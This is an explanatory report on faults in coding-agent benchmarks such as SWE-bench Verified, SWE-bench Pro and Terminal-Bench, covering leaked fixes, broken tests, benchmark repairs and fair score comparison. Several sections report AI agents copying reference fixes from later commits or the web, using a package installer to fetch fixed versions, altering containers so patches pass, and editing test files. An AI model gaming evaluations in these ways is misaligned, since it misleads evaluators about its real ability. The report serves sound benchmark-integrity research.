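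The 32.67% figure is a poor guide to current scores on SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved only an eighth of the tasks, and such a weak agent probably does best on tasks where the issue contains the answer. The figure also includes solutions in comments, whereas Epoch AI describes the standard input as the code and the issue description.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports several issues in Verified whose text gives the gold patch word for word and names the files to change. OpenAI's reviewers had little reason to remove them in 2024, because they rated whether an issue gave too little information, not too much. These tasks are very easy, so they raise every agent's score without testing much. An agent that uses the issue text isn't cheating, though, since a developer would read it too.

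### Later commits in the repository's history

The projects in SWE-bench use Git, a program that stores versions of a project as commits. The agent starts with the version from before the fix, but the Git history in the sandbox image may also contain later commits, including the fix. An agent that searches the history can then copy the fix.

SWE-bench's maintainers had written code to remove the later commits, but it missed some. In 2025, a user reported on the project's GitHub page that agents were finding them. In one run, an agent working on pytest 5.2.4 noticed that a later version had already fixed the bug, and decided to apply the same fix. The maintainers called the leak an ordinary bug that seemed to affect only recent models. They corrected the images, and more clean-up followed in early 2026, according to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from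 the coding-tool company Cursor.

A member of the SWE-bench team said that the leak had affected a tiny fraction of agents, in a tiny fraction of their runs, and did not change the overall picture. That statement was based on a quick preliminary search by people who had no automatic way to examine old runs, so the number of affected runs is unknown.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later searched its own logs more systematically. It used a language model to flag suspicious runs and human reviewers to confirm the successful cases of cheating. The logs covered 498 Verified tasks, with one attempt per task for each model. Claude Opus 4 viewed later commits in some runs, but CAISI found no case where it viewed the fix for its task. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases.

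At least one published Verified score did change. IQuestLab first reported 81.4% for its model IQuest-Coder-V1, then corrected this to 76.2%. A web review, aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, attributes the error to outdated images that still contained later commits. Two runs of the same agent rarely differ by 5.2 points, so these commits probably explain much of the drop, though the set-up may have changed in other ways too. The notes on SWE-bench's leaderboard page don't mention the problem or any corrected scores.

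The case also shows that correcting the official images doesn't help evaluators who keep using old copies. A correction for one benchmark also may not cover related ones. *Claw-SWE-Bench* reports that the image-building code removed later commits from Python repositories but not from those in other languages. This matters for SWE-bench Multilingual, which includes other languages, but not for Verified, which is all Python. When the researchers removed the later commits from Multilingual, none of eight models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points.

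### Looking up the fix online

Every fix in SWE-bench Verified is public on GitHub, and other websites have copies. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports 40 web searches for 20 of the tasks. Seven led directly to the answer and another 23 to part of it. As Yang and colleagues emphasise, this shows only that an agent with web access could find the answers, not that any agent did.

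CAISI found agents looking up answers online in its Verified logs from a period when it allowed network access so that they could install software. OpenAI's o3 solved two tasks after reading a newer version of the code, which could have added 0.4 points to its score. In their summary of CAISI's review, Hamin and Edelman say that at least 0.1% of all Verified runs were solved this way.

Some models look up fixes far more often than others. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 312 of 439 attempts with network access, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen models passed 96% of the scored attempts in which they fetched the fix and 71% of those in which they never used the network. Part of this difference may come from the tasks, since fixes for some tasks are easier to find. The researchers initially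 relied on the prompt to keep agents offline, but later blocked the network itself and discarded all results from runs with web access.

The largest count of copied fixes comes from SWE-bench Pro. While preparing the revised version, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of these tasks but failed the other 114, which are about 16% of the 731 tasks in the original benchmark.

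The model could therefore solve about two-thirds of the 351 tasks without copying. It may also have been able to fix some of the bugs in the other 114. At the time, the tests for many Pro tasks required details missing from the instructions, which a copied reference solution would already contain.

Jain found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, or about 55% of all tasks. Blocking access to both the network and the repository history lowered the score by only 14.1 points, so retrieving the fix seems to have made the difference in about a quarter of those cases.

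*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of removing only the later commits. The table compares the main results.

| Benchmark | Model | Route closed | Before | After | Drop in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | IQuest-Coder-V1 | History | 81.4% | 76.2% | 5.2 | aicybr |
| Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | History | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 | Gupta and colleagues |
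| Pro | GPT-5.4 | History | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 | Gupta and colleagues |
| Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | History and internet | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 | Jain |
| Pro | Composer 2.5 | History and internet | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 | Jain |
| Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | History and internet | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 | Jain |

The same model can behave differently in different set-ups. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points on SWE-bench Pro in Gupta and colleagues' experiment but less than 1 point in Jain's, although Jain closed more routes. The prompts may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues encouraged Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls, which may have led them to explore the history more. Jain also saw more lookups after instructing a model to work without stopping.

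Telling a model to inspect the commit history can make the leak's effect much larger. Gupta and colleagues did this with two Qwen models, which scored 17 and 21 points higher than they did with the later commits removed. But access doesn't always help. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a coding model that was trained with such lookups blocked, and its score fell slightly when the restriction was lifted. The paper suggests that the model had never learned to use the history well.

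### What do the SWE-bench Pro results imply for Verified?

The Pro results show that strong models will copy public fixes if they can, which can add more than 10 points to a score. Verified's fixes are also public, so the same could happen there when an evaluator allows network access.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to Verified, because a lookup, like memory, helps only on tasks that the agent would otherwise fail, and strong models fail fewer tasks there. If a model solves 90% of the tasks without help, lookups can add at most 10 points. CAISI's low figures also don't show how much lookups raise the scores of 2026 models. In Jain's experiments, the gap was under 1 point for Opus 4.6 and 14.1 points for Opus 4.8, while GPT models generally had smaller gaps.

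A reader therefore needs to know what the evaluator blocked. On Verified, Epoch AI blocks access to the network and the repository's later history, but the agent can still read the earlier history, as a developer could. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of broader programming tasks, handles the history the same way. Jain's set-up hides all the history until grading, which is simpler but also removes information the agent could legitimately use.

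Stricter rules can penalise honest work. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), the evaluators ban commands that read the commit history. For some agents, they count a successful run as a failure if its log contains such a command. A run could therefore fail even if the agent read only old commits. The evaluators also block web access, and accept that agents then can't open the links and images in some issues.

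An agent may still find the answer when its network access is only partly restricted. Jain lets agents reach only websites that distribute software packages, so that they can install what they need. But o3 sometimes used a package installer to get a newer version of the project it was supposed to repair. An evaluator who allows installations should therefore also restrict which versions the agent can download.

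### Why grade in a fresh container?

An agent may install libraries, change settings and leave temporary files behind while it works. If the tests then run in the same container, the result depends on these changes as well as on the patch. A patch that works in the agent's container might therefore fail for a user who receives only the patch.

An agent's changes to its container can also make a correct patch fail. When Dan and colleagues compared three scaffolds, they ran the tests in the container that the agent had used. Mismatched versions of Node caused 13 crashes, and a fresh container would probably have prevented most of them.

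For the main results on SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues use a stricter procedure, which they call the locked protocol:

1. The container has internet access during set-up, before the agent starts.
2. While the agent works, the container can reach only the service that runs the model. The scaffold's web tools are off, and the repository's history does not contain the fix.
3. The evaluation harness saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the image and runs the tests there. Only this result counts. The network is open again at this stage because some tasks need to download software.
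4. The evaluators check the patches for suspicious additions and the logs for signs that the agent obtained outside material.

They also ran Claude Opus 5 with the network open to see what the protocol prevents. It contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. These counts don't show how many tasks it solved by copying.

With the network closed, some agents could not download a library they needed and altered their containers instead. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this on three tasks, and Opus 5 and Inkling did too. Their patches passed the tests in the altered containers but failed in fresh ones. Three tasks are about 0.5 points on this benchmark, so the measured effect was small.

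A fresh container can't detect a deceptive change inside the patch, so the protocol includes the fourth step. It also doesn't stop a model from reproducing fixes it memorised in training.

### Has interference raised scores on Verified?

The official evaluation harness grades patches in a separate container. CAISI found that several models had edited test files on Verified, o4-mini on eight tasks and the others on one or two each. None of these edits helped, because the grader restores the files before grading. An evaluator who rebuilds the pipeline and grades in the agent's container could lose part of this protection.

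Gupta and colleagues' results also suggest that published scores don't depend on changes outside the patch. They graded patches in a separate container and matched or exceeded the developer's published Verified score for 19 of the 20 models that had one. Claude Opus 5, for example, averaged 96.6% over five runs, compared with Anthropic's 96.0%. This comparison can't rule out inflation from memorised fixes, which would raise both scores.

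CAISI found five cases, all by o4-mini, where a patch passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. These make up 1% of o4-mini's attempts. Grading in a fresh container would not have changed these results, because the fault was in the patches and the tests did not catch it.

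## Do repaired or newer benchmarks remove these faults?

Repairing a benchmark can remove many of the faults in its tests and task descriptions, but the repaired tasks still use public fixes that models may have memorised. Newer or private tasks make it less likely that a model was trained on the answers. However, automated collections of newer issues get little human checking, and private benchmarks can be very small or impossible for outsiders to inspect.

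### OpenAI's reversal on SWE-bench Pro

On 23 February 2026, after auditing Verified, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended the public part of Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro until better evaluations were ready. Each of its 731 tasks comes with human-written requirements and interfaces, which should prevent cases like pylint-4551, where the tests require a function name that the issue doesn't mention. OpenAI said Pro was "not perfect". Its memory probe had also found some contamination on Pro, but much less often than on Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch.

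OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had now audited this benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways:

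- AI agents that could run the tests and read the repository investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced software engineers judged each task from its description, tests and gold patch before they saw the filter's analysis. This gave 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. This is a share of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for Verified. The 30% could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

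As with Verified, models can pass some broken tasks. The best model's score of 80.3% is about 587 solved tasks, but the agents judged only 531 tasks sound and the engineers only 482. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some of these had tests that checked too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. The model may have passed others by copying existing fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models took fixes from the repository history.

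OpenAI attributes the faults in both benchmarks to their tests, which come from pull requests. Developers write these tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, rather than to define what any correct solution must do. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI again published its finding without the verdict on each task.

### How Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired Pro

In October 2026, Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2. To find suspect tasks, Dan and colleagues had an AI agent compare each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, and a human auditor reviewed the results. They also ran four combinations of model and scaffold on every task and had an AI judge decide whether the model or the task caused each failure. These failures revealed 39 suspect tasks that the comparison had missed. Some faults become visible only when a capable agent writes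 a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

The two audits flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours judging them, about two hours per task. When they revised a task's instructions, a second engineer wrote a solution from the new text alone, without having seen the original task or the reference solution. The team kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Passing this check is good evidence that the instructions contain enough information, but it can't show that every other correct solution would pass or that the tests catch wrong ones.

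After a final review of the whole set, Dan and colleagues had repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642:

| Fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| The grading set-up or container is faulty | 228 | 19 |
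| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The total of 480 is 66% of the original tasks, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. But more than half of the repairs are to the grading set-up or container, and many of these are small. For example, some scripts that used to run all of a repository's tests now run only the relevant ones. The faults in instructions and tests (the first four rows) add up to 212 tasks, or 29%, close to OpenAI's figure.

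The engineers did not write new tests, so they removed nearly all the tasks whose tests they judged too weak. In one task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests covered only the error cases of a new cache, so a function that never found anything in the cache would have passed.

### What do scores of 99% imply about earlier failures?

On V2, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks (99.4%). The weakest of the 11 systems, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. Each task was solved by at least one of the leading models, so none is impossible.

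Many failures on the original version therefore probably came from the tasks rather than the models' limits. The clearest evidence is a repair that changed only the grading. In another flipt task, a correct patch also has to update a sample configuration file, which the hidden tests replace with their own version. The old grader could not overwrite an agent's edited copy, so it failed the patch. This kind of conflict caused 44 failed runs across Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 on the original version and none after the repair.

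Clearer instructions also helped. In a task from the security scanner vuls, an agent has to report the names of installed Mac applications. The tests expected "Sample" for an application whose name could not be read, but the original instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No configuration solved the task until the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, after which all five systems solved it. Dan and colleagues report 27 such revisions. Every configuration had failed 18 of these tasks with the old instructions, and all the leading systems now solve 15.

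It would still be wrong to subtract an old Pro score from a V2 score and attribute the difference to faulty tasks, because several other things changed:

- **The set of tasks.** Take a model that solved 587 of the original 731 tasks. If it had failed all 89 of the removed tasks, its score would rise from 80.3% to 91.4% without any repairs. If it had solved all 89, its score would fall to 77.6%.
- **Access to the answers.** V2 blocks the internet and later commits, which lowers the scores of models that used to copy fixes. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a rival repair that Dan and colleagues describe, blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while only 15 results changed the other way.
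- **The models.** Many of the systems tested on V2 are newer than those behind the early Pro scores.

To isolate the effect of the repairs, an evaluator would have to run the same agents on the old and new versions of the 642 tasks, with identical network rules. Even then, memorised answers could raise the scores.

V2 also can't rank the best models reliably. Dan and colleagues therefore offer a Hard subset of 51 tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. They selected it from tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, so lower scores were to be expected. Each task is worth about 2 percentage points, and the subset does not separate the top four systems. The full set is more useful for comparing cheaper models, or for checking that a new version of a product is no worse than the last.

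### Do faults change the scores or the rankings?

The repair of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, allows a cleaner comparison because the same 19 agents were run on both versions. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and AI models had reviewed version 2.0 before its release and also searched it for ways to cheat. Users still filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks within months.

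For version 2.1, the team used AI agents to gather evidence about each task, suggest a diagnosis and rerun the reference solution, but a human maintainer decided on each repair. They repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had more than one fault: in 16, the instructions did not match the tests, 12 had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed, and eight had problems with the environment or resources. The human decision mattered, since only 57% of the tasks that the agents flagged were repaired, and the agents missed 29% of the repaired tasks.

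Scores rose by as much as 12 percentage points, but the order of the agents hardly changed, and no agent moved more than three places. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979).

Five tasks caused most of the change:

| Task | Average pass rate, version 2.0 | Average pass rate, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
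| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |

Agents had often solved these tasks, but the old tests rejected their solutions. Together, the five repairs add about 3.4 points to the average score on all 89 tasks. Some other repairs made tasks harder to pass. The pass rate for overfull-hbox fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the old grader had accepted bad output. A faulty build had left it without the correct answer to compare against.

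A test that rejects nearly every agent's solution lowers all scores by a similar amount and does not change the ranking. Repairs change the ranking when they help some agents more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code made a large gain and rose three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents could rarely benefit from fairer tests.

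The high correlation is less reassuring for models with similar scores. The 19 agents' scores ranged from below 40% to much higher, and a few tasks can't reorder agents that are 20 points apart. Similarly, the stronger tests for Verified barely changed the order of a varied group of models but reshuffled the closely matched top agents.

Repairs don't settle how much time an agent should get, either. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ended at the time limit. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard scaffold, but much of Codex's apparent advantage was speed. Most of the gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues gave the agents up to 32 times as long, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5.

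### Should a repair change the tests or the instructions?

If the tests require something that the instructions don't mention, a maintainer can either add the requirement to the instructions or loosen the tests. Buchanan and colleagues more often loosened the tests, because adding the requirement gives the agent part of the solution. But Dan and colleagues never changed a test to fit the instructions, arguing that a weaker test changes what the benchmark measures. They removed the task if a test depended on how the developer had written the fix.

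Adding a requirement to the instructions can make a task easier than the original problem, for example by naming a function that a developer would have had to design. Loosening a test can let wrong patches pass, as happened in Aggarwal and Hu's control experiment on Verified. The choice between these repairs also affects what the new score means, which is another reason not to compare it directly with the old one.

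### Fresh issues

A benchmark built from new issues can reduce contamination without anyone having to inspect a model's training data. For their benchmark, SWE-rebench, Badertdinov and colleagues compare each issue's date with the model's release date and mark results where the model could have seen the fix. They also run each model several times with the same scaffold, which removes much of the variation between published set-ups. However, the scaffold doesn't use models' built-in tool calls, so it may put models that rely on them at a disadvantage.

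Keeping up a steady supply of tasks means less human checking. An AI model works out how to install each project, and it found a working method for at least one task in only 31% of the repositories. Projects that are hard to install are therefore probably underrepresented. Another model, trained on the labels from OpenAI's 2024 review, assesses whether the issue is clear and the tests are fair. It was right about the tests 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common label. It was right about the clarity of the issue 79% of the time, no better than always giving the more common label.

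*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, with 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories and plans for monthly updates. An AI agent builds each container and can install only library versions that existed at the time of the issue. This prevents many of the version problems that affect rebuilt SWE-bench images. The team also ran the tests several times and dropped tasks with inconsistent results.

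OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of Verified but only 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live with the same settings. Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents are overfitted to the older benchmark, but the new tasks also seem harder. Their median gold patch changes 24 lines. About 90% of Verified tasks fall into two groups, whose fixes average 5 and 14 lines. The agent solved 48% of the new tasks that needed a change of fewer than five lines in one file.

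The agent did slightly better on new issues from projects that are also in SWE-bench (23.0%) than on new issues from other projects (18.9%), but the gap could be due to chance. Its success rate showed no clear trend across issues from early 2024 to early 2025, although it was more likely to have seen the fixes for the older ones. Memory of individual fixes therefore probably explains less of the 24-point drop than difficulty and task quality do.

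Once new tasks are public, later models can train on them, so the maintainers have to keep replacing them. Scores from different months are then based on different tasks, and a model can appear to improve because the later month's issues were easier.

### Private tasks

OpenAI has called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. A developer who writes a task from scratch can make its description and tests match and keep both off the internet. OpenAI describes this work as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

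Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) shows how cost can limit the number of tasks in a benchmark. Specific Labs licensed private code from companies, so the solutions were not on the public internet, but the benchmark has only ten tasks. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task eight times. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, scored 38.8%. With so few tasks, the standard error of that score could be as high as 15 percentage points despite the repeated attempts.

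Secrecy also makes a benchmark hard to check. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE, on which the company reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Outsiders can't tell whether the tasks have the same faults as Verified. Private tasks may not stay secret, because an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's servers has to send the tasks there.

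One compromise is to publish only part of a benchmark. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) asks agents to build 17 web products through a series of feature requests. Replit, which sells a coding agent and uses the benchmark to choose models, released eight products with the grader and kept nine private. Outsiders can inspect the method on the public products. If a model later does much better on those than on the private ones, it may have trained on the public ones.

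Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) also changes what counts as success. A solution earns points for the criteria it meets and gets zero if it fails an essential one. The criteria cover design as well as correctness, which addresses METR's finding that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, which leaves much more room for improvement than Verified does. But the score depends on the criteria and weights Cognition chose, and Cognition sells its own coding agent.

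### Is saturation simply normal?

Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, responded to OpenAI's criticism on Hacker News. Press said Verified was saturated at 93.9%, and argued that every benchmark eventually becomes saturated and that any model still below that score had room to improve. The SWE-bench team had already built successors. In one, CodeClash, models compete against each other, so there is no fixed solution to memorise.

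Other commenters objected that saturation was not OpenAI's main complaint. An unsaturated benchmark can still reject correct patches or reward memorization. One of them said that a model that scores 40% is worse than one that scores 90%, but a model that scores 93% may not be better than one that scores 90%.

Repairing Terminal-Bench supports this distinction, because it changed agents' scores much more than their broad order. Verified can therefore still identify a much weaker model. The comparison is less reliable if the models have memorised different amounts of the benchmark, and neither stronger tests nor clearer instructions can correct for that.

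## How can scores from different laboratories be compared fairly?

A fair comparison requires two agents that attempted the same tasks under the same rules, and a result for every task. Laboratories' announcements seldom meet all these conditions. An evaluator can rerun the models in a shared scaffold, but a reader who has only the announced totals often cannot rank them fairly.

### What do laboratories still report?

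The leading American laboratories have largely stopped reporting scores on Verified. OpenAI stopped in February 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released that September, gives results on Terminal-Bench, FrontierCode and other coding benchmarks, but not on Verified. Anthropic published a Verified score for Claude Opus 5 in July but none for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), from late November, compares eight models from seven developers on five benchmarks, none of which is Verified. The models include Google's Gemini 4 Neon and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1.

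Google and several Chinese laboratories still announced Verified scores in the first half of 2026. The AI product directory There's An AI For That collects such scores with a short note on the test conditions. In the table below, the first two rows come from the laboratories' own documents and the last three from the directory.

| Model | Score | Tasks counted | Runs averaged | Other conditions |
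|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 477 | More than one, judging by the arithmetic | OpenAI's own set-up; 23 tasks left out |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 500 | 5 | No tasks left out |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | Not listed | Not listed | Written reasoning |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80.4% | Not listed | Not listed | Written reasoning, agent |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | Not listed | 4 | Written reasoning, agent |

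The directory doesn't list a scaffold or effort setting for its three scores. The scores are within two tasks of each other, so a difference in scaffold or effort setting could change their order.

Arithmetic can sometimes recover a missing detail. A single run on 500 tasks can only produce a multiple of 0.2%, so a score of 80.9% must be an average or come from a different number of tasks. For GPT-5, solving 357 of 477 tasks would give 74.8% and solving 358 would give 75.1%, so OpenAI's 74.9% is probably an average over several runs.

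The effort setting also affects whether a comparison is fair. OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from several effort levels. If two levels perform about equally well, choosing the higher score afterwards raises the result slightly through luck, as publishing the best of several runs does. This effect grows with the number of levels tested.

### Three ways to set up a comparison

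To compare models, an evaluator can run all of them in the same scaffold. SWE-bench's maintainers do this in their bash-only ranking, using the same mini-SWE-agent configuration for every model. They fix general bugs and clarify the prompt, but don't tune the set-up to raise scores. Each result has a mini-SWE-agent version number, although many new versions make no changes that affect the ranking.

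Testing models with the same scaffold, which gives them only a command line, shows which model solves more tasks in that setup. Zhang and colleagues point out that the ranking holds for that scaffold and may not hold for another.

A company choosing a coding tool wants to know which product works best as sold, so an evaluator can run each model in its developer's own scaffold. In *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis gives Astra in OpenAI's Codex a score of 67 on its index of coding agents, about level with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 in Claude Code and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 in Muse Code. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code leads with 70.

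A buyer can directly use this ranking and the finding that Astra costs less than half as much per task as Fable 5. But the 3-point lead is for Fable 5.1 combined with Claude Code, and Astra might score higher if both models ran in the same scaffold.

A crossed design runs every model in every scaffold. It shows how much the score changes with the model and with the scaffold, and whether the models rank in the same order in every scaffold. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the variance due to each, the interaction between model and scaffold, and the number of model pairs whose order reverses. This design is the most informative but also the most expensive, since three models and three scaffolds require nine evaluations.

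A cheaper compromise is to run each model in both a shared scaffold and its developer's own. Epoch AI has moved in this direction since February 2026 by including results from Claude Code and Codex alongside those from its own simple loop.

### Is one scaffold fair to every model?

Gorinova and colleagues note that a developer may train a model with particular tools and conventions. A scaffold that uses different ones puts that model at a disadvantage, so testing every model with the same scaffold may still favor some of them.

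Two models can change order when they are run in the same scaffold instead of being compared on their developers' scores. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, a non-profit research organisation, not the government centre CAISI), reports that developers had announced SWE-bench Pro scores of 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. When CAIS ran both models in Terminus-2, a scaffold with only a command line, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%. GPT models consistently scored higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, by 4 points for GPT-5.4 and by as much as 25 for GPT-5.

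An evaluator could adapt the scaffold to each model. Epoch AI warns that this risks "hill-climbing", in which the evaluator keeps adjusting the scaffold until the score rises. The model then looks better on these tasks without becoming more useful on others. The comparison also depends on how much time the evaluator spent on each model.

Even a small adaptation can make a close result hard to interpret. When OpenAI tested Astra on FrontierCode, it added an instruction, similar to one in Codex, to reuse existing utilities, avoid excessive test files and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it did not optimise the instruction for the benchmark. On the main set of tasks, Astra scored 53.3%, Opus 5 53.4% and Fable 5 53.5%. A reader can't tell whether the instruction helped Astra, or how the Claude models would have scored with it.

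Evaluators can reduce the mismatch between models and a shared scaffold without tuning the scaffold for each model. Epoch AI gives every model both a text editor in Anthropic's style and a patch tool in OpenAI's style, because many developers have adopted these designs and their specifications are public. Each model can then use whichever tool it was trained to use. To go further, an evaluator could tune the scaffold for each model on a separate set of tasks, with the same tuning budget for every model, and freeze it before the real test.

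These measures can't make a scaffold neutral, so if two models' scores are close, the evaluator should test both models in at least one more scaffold before concluding that one is better.

### Two scores three points apart

In 2025, DeepSeek announced 57.6% for its model R1-0528 and OpenAI announced 54.6% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's lead is 3.0 points, or 15 tasks in a set of 500. It shrinks or disappears under most reasonable ways of making the two scores comparable.

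**Tasks.** DeepSeek's score corresponds to 288 of 500 tasks solved. OpenAI's score for GPT-4.1 covers only 477 tasks and corresponds to an average of about 260 solved. GPT-4.1's score on the full set would be 52.1% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks and 56.7% if it had solved them all. DeepSeek's lead is therefore between 0.9 and 5.5 points. It stays at 3.0 points if GPT-4.1 would have solved the missing tasks at the same rate as the other 477.

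OpenAI's score of 54.6% is probably an average over several runs, because no whole number of solved tasks out of 477 gives that percentage. DeepSeek used Agentless, which normally writes several candidate patches for each issue and submits one. If OpenAI allowed only one patch per run, DeepSeek's model had an advantage unrelated to the quality of its individual patches. To remove that advantage, an evaluator would have to give both models the same number of candidates and choose among them in the same way.

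**Scaffold.** The same DeepSeek model solved only 33% of tasks with Epoch AI's tools, so it might fall far behind GPT-4.1 if both models used a scaffold like that. GPT-4.1 might score higher in Agentless than the figure OpenAI reported, since the older GPT-4o scored higher in Agentless than in SWE-agent. Measuring the difference would require a new run.

OpenAI and DeepSeek announced only totals, so a reader can't apply the McNemar test, which needs paired results for each task, to the real data. Liu and colleagues found that, among leaderboard agents that solved 200 to 299 tasks, the stronger agent in a pair typically solved 82.8% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. The table uses that rate to estimate what the test would probably show, and treats OpenAI's average as if it were a single run.

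| GPT-4.1 on the 23 missing tasks | GPT-4.1's total | Solved only by R1-0528 | Solved only by GPT-4.1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails all | 260 | 73 | 45 | 0.01 |
| Solves its usual share | 273 | 62 | 47 | 0.18 |
| Solves all | 283 | 54 | 49 | 0.69 |

The lead is significant only in the first row, where GPT-4.1 gets no credit for the tasks that OpenAI left out. In the second row, which is more plausible, chance could easily explain the gap. The two scores therefore don't show that DeepSeek's agent was better than OpenAI's. They are even weaker evidence about the models, because the scaffolds differed too.

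Correcting the scores with arithmetic is unreliable. The correction might subtract a few points for missing tasks, add the gain that another model got from Agentless, and subtract another point or two for memory limits or weak tests. But each of these effects comes from a study of particular models in a particular set-up, and may differ elsewhere. The effects also overlap. A better scaffold might help solve some of the same tasks that extra memory would, so adding the two gains would count those tasks twice.

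When task results are public, readers can count the tasks on which two agents disagree instead of guessing, but the difference in scores may still not be significant. On the public leaderboard, even the first- and eighth-placed agents, 2.8 points apart, did not differ significantly in Liu and colleagues' paired test. A reader should report such a pair as unranked rather than equal.

### What should a laboratory disclose?

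Most of the difficulties in this example come from missing information, which is also a problem on the public leaderboard. When Liu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of models and scaffolds, they found that only 61 of the leaderboard's 134 Verified submissions (46%) carry a single usable model tag. They could not include the other 73 in their analysis. They also had to standardise the names by hand, because one model appears as both "claude-sonnet-4" and "claude-4-sonnet", and some submissions give a web address instead of a name.

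Research papers also leave out details needed to compare scores. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for what seemed to be the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still could not tell which report to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed version in the meantime.

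They then scored twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four for simpler tests such as multiple-choice questions. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for its description of the benchmark, the scaffold, the model settings, the cost and the failures. The average was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the others. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models. None identified its container image by a digest, a fingerprint calculated from the image's contents. Several instead gave a tag, a label that its owner can later attach to a different image.

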